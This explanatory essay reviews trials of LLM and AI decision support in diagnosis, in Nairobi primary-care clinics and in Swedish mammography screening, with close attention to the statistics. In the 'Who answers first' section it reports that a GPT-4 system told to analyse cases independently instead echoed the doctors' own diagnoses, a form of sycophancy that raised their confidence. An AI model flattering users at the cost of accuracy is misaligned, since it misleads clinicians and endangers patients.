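Training requires doctors to be alert all the time, while a warning can direct their attention to the cases that need it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the team's third trial, in which 72 doctors diagnosed six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. The doctors needed at least ten hours of LLM training to take part, according to the registry summary *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*.

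One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, to show how far to trust it in general, and a rating for the particular case, given as a number and a coloured traffic light. Doctors who saw these additions scored 7.6 points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be trivial or substantial. The 7.6-point gain is roughly half the loss in the previous trial, but this trial had no group with error-free advice, so we can't tell what share of the harm the warnings undid.

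To set the light's colour, the software averages ratings from three LLMs of different families, each of which rates the accuracy of the recommendation. The registered plan, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva carries under the same title, lists the raters as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. One of the three was therefore the model that had supplied the advice.

Unlike cognitive forcing, this kind of warning changes how much a doctor can expect to gain from checking the chatbot's advice. Checking is more worthwhile when the advice is more likely to be wrong. A red light raises the doctor's estimate of that likelihood and a green light lowers it, so a busy doctor can spend time checking the advice most likely to contain a mistake.

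All this depends on the raters detecting the mistake. If three models have learned the same outdated rule, or if the vignette omits the fact that would rule out a diagnosis, they may rate a wrong answer at 85, 90 and 95. The average is 90, so the light is presumably green. More raters would not help, because they would share the error too. A false green light could be worse than no light, since it gives the doctor a reason to skip a check they might otherwise have made.

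Averaging can also hide a warning from one model. Ratings of 95, 90 and 25 average 70, the same as three ratings of 70, but a doctor might want to know that one model rated the diagnosis as badly wrong. Showing the lowest rating, or the spread, would reveal the disagreement but cause more false alarms.

The trial probably made the raters' job easier than it would be in a hospital. The researchers had inserted the errors by hand, so GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it had not made. In ordinary use, the errors would be the model's own, and a model that has just recommended a wrong diagnosis may well approve of it when asked again, so the other two raters would have to outvote it.

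Errors were also far more common in the trial than they should be in practice. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. When half the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights are justified. When one recommendation in twenty is wrong, only 30% are justified, and doctors may start to ignore the light. Live clinics have had to deal with this problem, but a trial with six vignettes in a single session is unlikely to reveal it.

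The doctors in the treatment group always saw the benchmark figure and the light together. The light probably helped more, because a figure for the normal ChatGPT would, if anything, have made advice with planted errors look more reliable than it was. But that is a guess, and a hospital that used only one of the two could not count on the same benefit.

### Who answers first

One of the forcing designs in the meal experiment made people commit to an answer first. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the doctor or the AI should answer first. The participants were 70 American doctors, nearly all specialists in internal medicine. The researchers used the same vignettes and marking scheme as Goh and colleagues. They customised GPT-4 with a long prompt, without retraining it.

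In the AI-first group, the doctor pasted the vignette into the chatbot and received five possible diagnoses and seven next steps before writing an answer. In the AI-second group, the doctor first answered using conventional resources, then pasted in both the vignette and the answer. The chatbot was instructed to analyse the case independently, then compare the two analyses in a table that marked agreements and disagreements and criticised each diagnosis. The doctor could then keep or revise the original answer. The AI-first group could get a similar comparison, and everyone could then discuss the case with the chatbot.

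Average scores were 85% when the AI answered first, 82% when it answered second and 75% without it. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant (interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points or more, so this result doesn't show that the order is unimportant.

The 75% comes from the first answers of the AI-second group, not from a separate group of doctors who never had AI. These doctors looked at each case twice, and the second look might have raised their scores a little even without the AI's opinion. The AI-first group didn't have this advantage, so its gain over the 75% is somewhat more convincing.

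Everett and colleagues also scored the final diagnosis and next steps separately, calling these "clinically actionable decisions". On these, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher than the AI-second group (interval 1.1 to 16). This was one of several secondary measures, so the result is only a lead for a larger trial to follow up. AI-first doctors were also slightly faster, taking about ten and a half minutes per case against eleven and a half, but the difference was significant only when the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the procedure.

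Doctors who saw the AI's answer first could anchor on it and still do at least as well, because the AI was good at these vignettes and the researchers had planted no errors. Anchoring on an adviser that is usually right raises the average score. In a trial like the second one in Lahore, where half the recommendations were wrong, the same tendency could have put the AI-first group behind.

A doctor who answers first leaves a record of what they would have done alone, so the AI-second group also shows which answers the AI changed. After doctors consulted the AI, scores for actionable decisions rose in 52 cases, stayed the same in 83 and fell in 12 (about 8%). Most of the falls were a single point out of four. Everett and colleagues argue that decisions about deploying such tools should take account of how often doctors do worse after consulting the AI and how likely this is to injure a patient.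 A hospital could not easily measure either if the AI always answered first.

The order of answering also affected the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues checked whether all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list. All three appeared in 3% of cases when the AI had not seen any doctor's answer and in 48% when it had. For next steps, the figures were 24% and 52%. The prompt had told the AI to finish its own analysis before considering the doctor's.

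Everett and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A doctor who has overlooked a diagnosis needs a second opinion from an adviser who has not just read the doctor's list. Agreement from an adviser who has read it is weak evidence that the list is right, but the doctor sees only that the AI agrees. Over 95% of participants in both groups reported that the AI's recommendations increased their confidence in their own list of diagnoses.

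This fault should be easy to prevent, unlike human anchoring. The software could send the vignette to the model by itself, store the analysis, and only then submit the doctor's answer for comparison. The trial's system received both in one message, with an instruction to ignore the doctor's answer when forming its own analysis. Separating the two steps would let the doctor answer first, and keep practising diagnosis, without influencing the second opinion. Everett and colleagues did not test this arrangement or measure how answering before or after the model affects a doctor's unaided skill over time.

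### What the doctor adds

In all three trials that tested the AI alone, it scored higher than the doctors who used it. Everett and colleagues give the AI's score alone as 90% in their abstract and 87% in their results. The 90% is probably a rounded median, since they mention a median of 89.5% elsewhere, and the 87% is probably a mean.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
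| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Lahore, 2025 | 43% | 71% | about 83% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% or 90% |

The doctors in Goh's trial closed only about a tenth of the gap between their colleagues' score and the AI's. When the AI answered first, the doctors in Everett's trial closed at least two-thirds of it, on the same vignettes and with an AI that was no better. This supports the view that Goh's doctors had mostly failed to get good answers out of the chatbot, because Everett's system received the whole vignette and a tested prompt every time. It doesn't prove it, because more of Everett's doctors had used generative AI before, and all of them watched a demonstration at the start.

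However, complementarity requires assisted doctors to do better than the AI alone, and Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. A doctor who copied the AI's answer without reading it would have scored as well as the AI. On these vignettes, then, the trials give no sign that the doctor's judgement added anything to the AI's.

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) announced a study in *Science* of a newer system, MAI-DxO. The system simulates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, request information and weigh the evidence before settling on an answer. *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (ICT&health, 2026) describes the test, which is more demanding than a vignette because the AI or the doctor starts with a few facts about a patient and must ask for the rest or order tests. One AI program supplies the answers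 from the original record, and another compares the final diagnosis with the documented one.

MAI-DxO was right 83.2% of the time on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist doctors who could consult reference materials were right 36.1% of the time. On 325 records of emergency admissions, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. In another study, which Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) summarises, an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct emergency diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

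The formula for team accuracy shows how good a doctor must be at spotting errors to improve on such a system. As before, p is the AI's accuracy, h the doctor's accuracy alone, and a and b the shares of right and wrong advice that the doctor accepts. The team beats the AI only if the errors that the doctor corrects outnumber the right answers that the doctor spoils, which means that

(1 − b)/(1 − a) > p(1 − h)/[(1 − p)h]

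The left side is how many times more likely the doctor is to reject a wrong diagnosis than a right one. It must exceed 4.6 with Microsoft's figures for emergency cases and 8.8 for the journal cases. In Shaw and Nave's third puzzle experiment, the ratio was about 1.7 normally and 5.3 with pay and immediate feedback. Solving puzzles differs from diagnosing patients, but the comparison suggests that a generalist who overrules such a system on instinct will usually make matters worse.

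According to the Korean journalist Park Jeong-min (2026), in *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than doctors"), the technology site TechCrunch criticised the study for comparing the AI with internists or general practitioners, when specialists or teams would handle cases this hard in a real hospital. A more accurate specialist (higher h) faces a lower threshold. At h = 0.80, the emergency figure falls from 4.6 to about 1.02, so such a specialist would need to be only slightly better than chance at telling wrong advice from right. The study does not show how accurate specialists would have been.

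A more basic reply is that the calculation includes only the doctor's decision to accept or reject an answer. In a clinic, the doctor also produces the information that the AI reads. Everett and colleagues point out that in their vignettes somebody had already questioned and examined the patient and chosen the tests. Microsoft's test does require the AI to decide what to ask, but the replies come from a record that a clinician wrote after taking a history. A real patient may forget a symptom, misunderstand the question or play down how much they drink.

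Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) notes that the OpenAI model in the study worked from text alone, whereas clinicians also have to attend to images, sounds and nonverbal cues. A text-only simulation may therefore overestimate the AI. It may also underestimate doctors, who cannot use some of their skills when they have only a written record.

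The choice of cases also matters. Medical journals publish cases because they are unusual, and records of emergency admissions leave out the people the hospital sent home. In general practice, many patients have something minor that will pass. An AI that excels at identifying rare diseases could do harm there by prompting unnecessary tests, and a benchmark in which every case ends in a documented diagnosis would not reveal that harm. ICT&health also mentions earlier research in which general-purpose chatbots diagnosed poorly, and warns that success in a structured simulation may not carry over to everyday care.

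None of this proves that the doctor should have the final word. If a doctor's advantage lies in examining the patient, a hospital could have doctors or nurses collect the findings and let the AI draw the conclusion. The case for letting the doctor decide is stronger when someone has to notice that the AI's account does not fit the patient. In Everett's trial, for example, the AI stated that a patient had a fever. After a doctor objected, it corrected this, giving the temperature as 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), which is below the usual threshold. The correct temperature was in the written case, so a second program might also have caught the error. At the bedside, however, the contradicting fact may be something that only the person in the room has seen. Everett and colleagues add that the division of work will also depend on policies about who is responsible for medical decisions.

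David Reich, the chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, told Michigan Public that the open question is "how the heck do you introduce it into clinical workflows" so that care improves. Microsoft has started a study of real patients in emergency and hospital care with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, according to Park. Such a study could record what doctors noticed that the AI had no access to, and how often those observations changed the diagnosis.

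## Nairobi clinics: an AI that interrupts only when it sees an error

The doctors in the diagnostic trials worked through written cases. Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, introduced an LLM into ordinary consultations, where clinicians have a patient in front of them and more waiting. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has trained for three years plus an internship and treats everything from coughs to chest pain, often with no specialist to ask. Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks and comments on the clinical officer's notes. Penda has built two versions, which differ mainly in when the advice appears and how easy it is to ignore.

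### A button that clinicians often did not press

In 2019 and 2020, Penda had already built decision trees into its electronic patient record to remind clinicians of the guidelines for some common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, though other quality work was under way at the same time. The decision trees covered few conditions and did little for history-taking or diagnosis in general.

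The first version of AI Consult, which Penda launched in February 2024, could comment on any case, but only when the clinician pressed a button and chose what to get feedback on. Korom and colleagues put its use at about 60% of visits. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports a lower figure, 22% of 258,106 visits between February and October 2024, with use climbing from 4% to 47% over the period. By either count, a large share of visits got no second check.

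A button works only if the clinician suspects something is wrong. A clinical officer who is sure a baby has a cold has no reason to press it, so the tool may miss the confident mistakes it could best correct. The mixed-methods study draws the same conclusion and recommends looking for alternatives to advice on request.

Clinicians who did ask the AI for advice often changed nothing in their notes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 records from mid-2024. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of records, yet clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of cases. The reviewers also found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records, and 67 of these (58%) ended up in the final notes.

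An earlier audit by Penda's own staff had found no harmful advice in 100 cases. If the true rate were the 7.8% that the later reviewers found, a sample of 100 would contain no harmful advice only about three times in 10,000. So the two teams probably had different standards for what counts as harm.

### Choosing the moment

The second version, from January 2025, runs in the background of every visit and returns a green, yellow or red response. Penda first planned to run the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but testing showed that this was too late. By then the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient, and it was uncomfortable to take it back because of something on the screen. A check that runs too early flags missing information that the clinician is about to type.

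Penda settled on running the AI's check when the clinician moves on from any of five fields in the record: the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medicines. In one case, a clinician entered a diagnosis of tonsillitis for a vomiting two-year-old whose blood test also showed anaemia. A red alert flagged the anaemia, and the clinician added it to the diagnosis while there was still time to treat it.

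Good timing also depends on speed. Penda chose OpenAI's GPT-4o partly because it answered quickly. In the first month, staff observing clinicians at work found that replies were arriving late because so many consultations were calling the model at once. Engineers rewrote the code and brought the average wait below three seconds. Some clinicians tended to write up the visit after the patient had left for the pharmacy, too late for any alert to be useful, so Penda coached them to type during the consultation.

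### How many alerts are too many

People who get too many unimportant or wrong warnings start to ignore them all, which is called alert fatigue. Penda controlled the number of alerts through the prompt, the written instructions given to the model with each case. The prompt defined each colour and gave examples. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, called for a red alert, because no examination is complete without them. Gaps in the patient's history also produced red alerts at first. Korom and colleagues concede that these alerts were not unreasonable, but to act on all of them, Penda's clinicians would have had to change drastically how they recorded histories, so Penda made the threshold more lenient.

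Other false alarms appeared only when staff used the tool. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) mentions alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take. During testing, staff also found that the software treated dismissing a red alert as leaving a field, so it checked the half-written notes and often raised another red alert. Engineers had to break this loop.

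The milder colours solved two smaller problems with the earliest design, which had only red pop-ups. It could not raise a moderate concern without interrupting, and it showed nothing when all was well, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. The table shows the final design, with the share of visits in which independent physicians later found an error, grouped by the colour of the last response on the diagnosis or treatment.

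| Colour | What the clinician sees | Diagnostic error | Treatment error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | A tick | 21% | 34% |
| Yellow | A bell, which the clinician may click or ignore | 35% | 54% |
| Red | A pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing | 46% | 68% |

Treatment errors were twice as common after red as after green, so the colours are informative. But a third of green visits still contained a treatment error, which makes the tick weak reassurance. For the choice of tests, the colour had no relation to the error rate. Interruptions were not rare either. Without the tool's influence, between 45% and 50% of visits would have drawn a red alert on the first check of at least one part of the record.

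### What managers did about ignored alerts

A red alert requires the clinician to click, but not to change anything. Penda's managers therefore tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one part of the record was still red at its last check. They could calculate it for clinicians without the tool too, because the software ran silently in those consultations and logged the alerts it would have shown. At first, in February 2025, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who saw the alerts were resolving hardly more problems than those who did not.

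In March Penda began what it calls active deployment. Branch managers and a respected colleague at each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limits and coached people individually. In training sessions, clinical leaders presented real cases in which a colleague had acted on a red alert and improved the patient's care. Managers told clinicians their left-in-red rates and how they ranked against their peers, which surprised many. They also publicly recognised those who used the tool well. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the rest. The least responsive clinicians improved at first and then slipped back.

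Using the left-in-red rate as a target, however, rewards clinicians for agreeing with the AI. A clinician who reads a wrong alert and rightly overrules it raises the rate as much as one who never reads the alert. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. Someone under pressure to clear such an alert could drop a correct treatment, or reword the notes until the colour changed. Penda had reviewed its red alerts and found them generally sound, so pushing clinicians to act on them probably did more good than harm. To encourage judgement as well, managers would need to review a sample of overruled alerts and check whether the clinician was right.

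### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda had randomly given AI Consult to half of the clinicians in each clinic, and Korom and colleagues compared the two halves. They report a total of 39,849 visits and 106 clinicians, although the visits in the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing who had used the tool.

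From March, when active deployment began, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it. Korom and colleagues report that the tool prevented one treatment error in about every 14 visits, which implies that the raters found such errors in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. UCSF's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary on the study, warns that these unusually high error rates, and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors, may have inflated the benefit. When two raters judged the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only modestly better than chance.

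In February, before active deployment, the reduction in treatment errors had been only 4%, with an interval that included zero. This fits the idea that coaching made the difference, but a rough calculation from the published intervals puts the change between the two periods just short of statistical significance. Penda was also still fixing the software in February, when replies were slow and red alerts did not always appear, so the study can't separate the effect of the coaching from that of the fixes.

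Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that drew a red alert on a first check fell from 45% to 35% over the study, but it did not fall among clinicians without the tool. Because a first check comes before any advice on that part of the record, Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes. They found the same decline in history-taking alone, so better histories leading to better treatment plans later in the visit could not fully explain it.

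This is encouraging but indirect evidence against deskilling. Clinicians with the tool also wrote longer notes, and some of the decline may come from learning to write notes that the model flags less often. Penda could test this cheaply by hiding the alerts from experienced users for a week and having physicians assess their work.

The study did not detect a benefit to patients. When staff telephoned eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. About 60% of patients had no recorded answer. Clinicians with the tool also took longer, a median of 16 minutes per visit compared with 13 for those without it.

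Penda's safety reports include two deaths that show why it matters whether a clinician sees an alert. One patient was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician did not have the tool, although the hidden system had logged several red alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen whose clinician had the tool, but it was early in the rollout and nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alerts.

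OpenAI supplies the model, paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis, so an independent trial was especially valuable.

### A trial that followed the patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the trial, which ran in Penda's 16 clinics from April to July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the analysis.

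The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. This raw failure rate was slightly higher with the AI, but after adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the AI. The odds are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment didn't, so a ratio of 0.77 means the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI.

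The two can point in opposite directions because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. The researchers randomised officers, not patients, and some officers saw many more patients than others. At the Zimmerman clinic 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. Suppose that treatment fails more often at Zimmerman, perhaps because sicker people go there, and that the AI cuts failures by a quarter in both places. With the real patient numbers and invented failure rates, the result would be:

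| Clinic | Failure with AI | Failure without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Pipeline | 0.75% | 1.0% |
| Both together | 2.8% | 2.2% |

The AI group does better in each clinic but worse overall, because nearly all of its patients come from the clinic where failure is common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Adjustment deals with it by comparing patients within the same clinic, and it accounts for differences between officers similarly.

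The adjusted ratio is therefore the better estimate, but it does not prove a benefit. Its interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase, which Agweyu and colleagues translate into between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the result as a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant. Readers could easily take that to mean that fewer patients in the AI group had a treatment failure, but slightly more did.

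The notes improved again. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians rated 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. This time visits were not noticeably longer, with a median of 11 minutes in both groups. The model cost four cents per patient.

### A thousand red alerts

The same panel examined 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and what the clinician did after each one. It rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, about 92% in total. It rated the advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42 cases and neutral in the remaining 40.

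Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases (19.5%), partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged their response unjustified in 716 cases (71.6%). Following bad advice could explain some of these, but not most. Even if the panel had judged the response unjustified in all 195 cases where clinicians followed the advice fully, that would leave 521 where they followed it only partly or not at all.

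This is underreliance on a large scale, similar to the reluctance to accept correct advice that Berger and colleagues measured. But Penda's clinical officers were trained clinicians treating real patients, and the software had made them acknowledge a warning of a critical problem. The Lahore trial's traffic light rated the AI's advice, whereas Penda's rates the clinician's work. People may be quicker to dismiss criticism than to doubt a suggestion, though neither trial tested this.

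Clinicians may also skim all the messages, including the red ones, because they have little time and expect only about half of the messages to help. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public that her team may see five or six patients an hour. She finds the recommendations helpful about half the time, and the rest less useful but seldom wrong. The researchers added no incentives or enforcement to promote the tool, so the trial shows how clinicians respond without strong pressure to act on its advice.

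Some of the 716 may also have had better reasons than the panel could see, since it had only the record to go on. Partial compliance was the most common response, and a clinician may have followed the important half of the advice and left out a test that the patient could not afford. The panel was also judging whether the advice was safe and appropriate, and such advice can still make little difference to the patient.

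Persuading clinicians to accept more advice would help only if the advice is as good as the panel thought. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for caution. In two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers wrote a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from an LLM. A physician then examined the same patient independently. The LLM's recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the plan away from the physician's as towards it. The health workers followed about a third of all recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking those that brought them closer to the physician. Penda's clinicians also seem to have rejected most of the advice from the first version of AI Consult without separating good from bad.

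### Why better notes did not clearly lead to healthier patients

The two Penda studies agree more than their headlines suggest. Both found better notes but no clear benefit to patients, and that difference needs explaining.

Ratings of notes may exaggerate the improvement. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write down more, and a rater who sees no mention of a question may assume that nobody asked it. The Kano study tested this. Academic physicians who read the notes of 59 patients found that the share of plans with errors fell by 16 percentage points after LLM feedback. Physicians who had examined the same patients found a drop of 4 points, which could have been chance. Across all the patients these examining physicians rated in the blinded comparison, the drop was about 1 point, even though they had found errors in 64% of the original plans, which left plenty of room for improvement.

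The 59 patients were not typical, because Abaluck and colleagues had chosen cases with serious errors or large changes. The academic physicians may also have been right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and the academics, who had more training, may have understood the long-term risks better. Kano's health workers also have less training than Penda's clinical officers and used a different tool. Still, the physicians who had met the patients saw much less benefit than those who had only read about them.

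Some of the Nairobi trial's results also suggest this. If the tool had greatly improved decisions, it should have changed specific ones. Yet the trial found no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics for fever, in the diagnosis or treatment of high blood pressure, or in referrals of malnourished children. Several of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed a modest change. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents per patient.

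The trial may have missed part of a real effect because some clinicians in the comparison group had been exposed to AI Consult. Both studies assigned the tool at random, so keener clinicians could not choose to join the AI group. But the trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same clinics. If the statistician assigned officers afresh, about half of the comparison group had probably been using AI Consult until the week before. Anything they had learned from it would have made the two groups more alike. Officers in both groups also worked side by side and could pass on tips, and a configuration error briefly gave some of the comparison group access.

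Rare outcomes are a more certain problem. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, a large effect to expect from advice that clinicians could ignore. Detecting a smaller fall, from 2% to 1.5%, would take about 36,000 patients by the standard formula, with the trial's own allowances for clustering and dropout. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* suggests that a study of hospital admissions and deaths might need more than 100,000.

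Fourteen days is also a short follow-up period. Many primary care patients get better whatever the clinician does, while untreated anaemia or high blood pressure may do damage over months or years. Njeri described a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose who she thought had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect that may need surgery. If she had sent him home, the cold would probably have cleared up within two weeks, and a trial like this one could have counted the visit as a success.

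## Breast cancer screening in Sweden: using AI to decide where people look twice

In the Nairobi clinics, the AI commented on work that a clinician had already done. A screening programme can use AI earlier, to decide how many people will examine each case. Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every 18 to 24 months. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. For every 1,000 women screened this way in south-west Sweden, radiologists recalled about 20 for further tests and found cancer in about five.

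The second reader catches some cancers that the first overlooks. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis that found a gain of 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women, or one for roughly every 2,300 second readings. Many countries have too few breast radiologists to sustain double reading. Two readers still miss some cancers, which later appear as interval cancers, the ones diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening. Interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis, so their rate is a central measure of how well screening works.

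### What the radiologists saw, and when

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a way to avoid most second readings. A computer randomly assigned each woman's scan to double reading without AI or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave every scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

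The radiologist knew the score before looking at the scan, because it appeared in the list of waiting cases and again on the image monitor. The radiologist first read the scan without further help. If the score was 8, 9 or 10, the radiologist then read it again with the suspicious areas marked. Scans that scored 1 to 7 had no marks. An extra flag identified roughly the riskiest 1% of scans, and radiologists were told to recall the women in this group unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

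For scans that scored 10, the second radiologist could also see the first one's assessment. This is normal practice in the region, but it means the second opinion was not independent. The AI could not recall or clear anyone, and radiologists could refer a difficult scan to a meeting where two of them decided jointly.

Lång and colleagues reported on the first 80,000 women in a safety analysis, which shows why the routing saves so much work. This is how the scans and cancers in the AI group were distributed:

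| AI score | Readers | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

If a second reader raises the number of cancers found by the same proportion in every row, the meta-analysis implies that finding one extra cancer would take about 160 second readings at a score of 10, about 2,200 at scores of 8 or 9, and more than 50,000 at scores of 1 to 7. These figures are rough, and the last could be far too high, because a radiologist who has just seen a low score may overlook more cancers than usual, leaving more for a second reader to find.

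When a share s of scans goes to two readers and the rest go to one, a programme needs an average of 1 + s readings per scan instead of 2. In MASAI, s was about 8%, including a few scans that the AI could not score, so the number of readings should have fallen by 46%. The joint meetings, which were about as common in both groups, reduced the saving to 44%. Lång and colleagues did not measure the hours saved, but they estimate that one radiologist reading 50 scans an hour would have needed 4.6 months less.

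### Using automation bias on purpose

MASAI's designers wanted the AI's score to sway the radiologists, whereas most of the designs in the earlier sections are meant to stop AI from swaying people. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on scans they knew were low-risk and to miss fewer cancers on scans they knew were high-risk.

This can be rational. Suppose a radiologist notices a spot that is 20 times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. Seeing the spot multiplies the odds of cancer by 20. Radiologists found cancer in 7.2% of scans that scored 10, so the spot raises the chance of cancer in such a scan to about 61%. They found it in 0.02% of scans that scored 1 to 7, where the spot raises the chance to only 0.4%. If the AI has already taken the spot into account, both figures are too high, but the spot should still worry the radiologist much more in a scan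 that scored 10.

The danger is that the score will be wrong for some women. If the AI misses a tumour and gives the mammogram a 3, the radiologist has a reason to look less carefully, and no second radiologist will check it.

Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harmful automation bias, since the false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. Radiologists also did not follow the extra flag automatically. They recalled only 189 of the 490 women who had it, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. But both findings concern only the risk that radiologists trust a high score too much. Trusting a low score too much leads to missed cancers, which only become visible later, as interval cancers.

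### What the final results proved

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the trial's interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial had randomly assigned 105,934 women, and the analysis did not include 19 of them. In the table, sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

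| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |

The last row comes from an earlier analysis of the trial, which an expert panel summarises in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. That analysis is the source of the widely quoted 29% rise in detection.

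MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a limit that the researchers choose in advance. They set the limit at 20% more interval cancers, taking the saving in work into account. The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The whole interval is below 1.20, so AI-supported reading passed the test.

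The data don't prove that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval extends well above 1. They fit anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the absolute difference was 0.21 fewer cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

The evidence of a reduction in interval cancers is weak. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. If a coin toss assigned each of these 175 cancers to a group, the split would be at least this uneven more than 40% of the time.

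Some reports nevertheless presented the reduction as a fact, including AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, refers to "significant decreases", but they were not statistically significant. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* accurately gives the 12% figure with the counts of 82 and 93, but does not mention that chance could explain the difference. Chance could also explain why fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were invasive (75 against 89) or large (38 against 48), which Gommers and colleagues report only descriptively.

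The trial's result is still useful for screening services that are short of radiologists. They can drop nearly half of their readings, and interval cancers will probably not rise by as much as a fifth.

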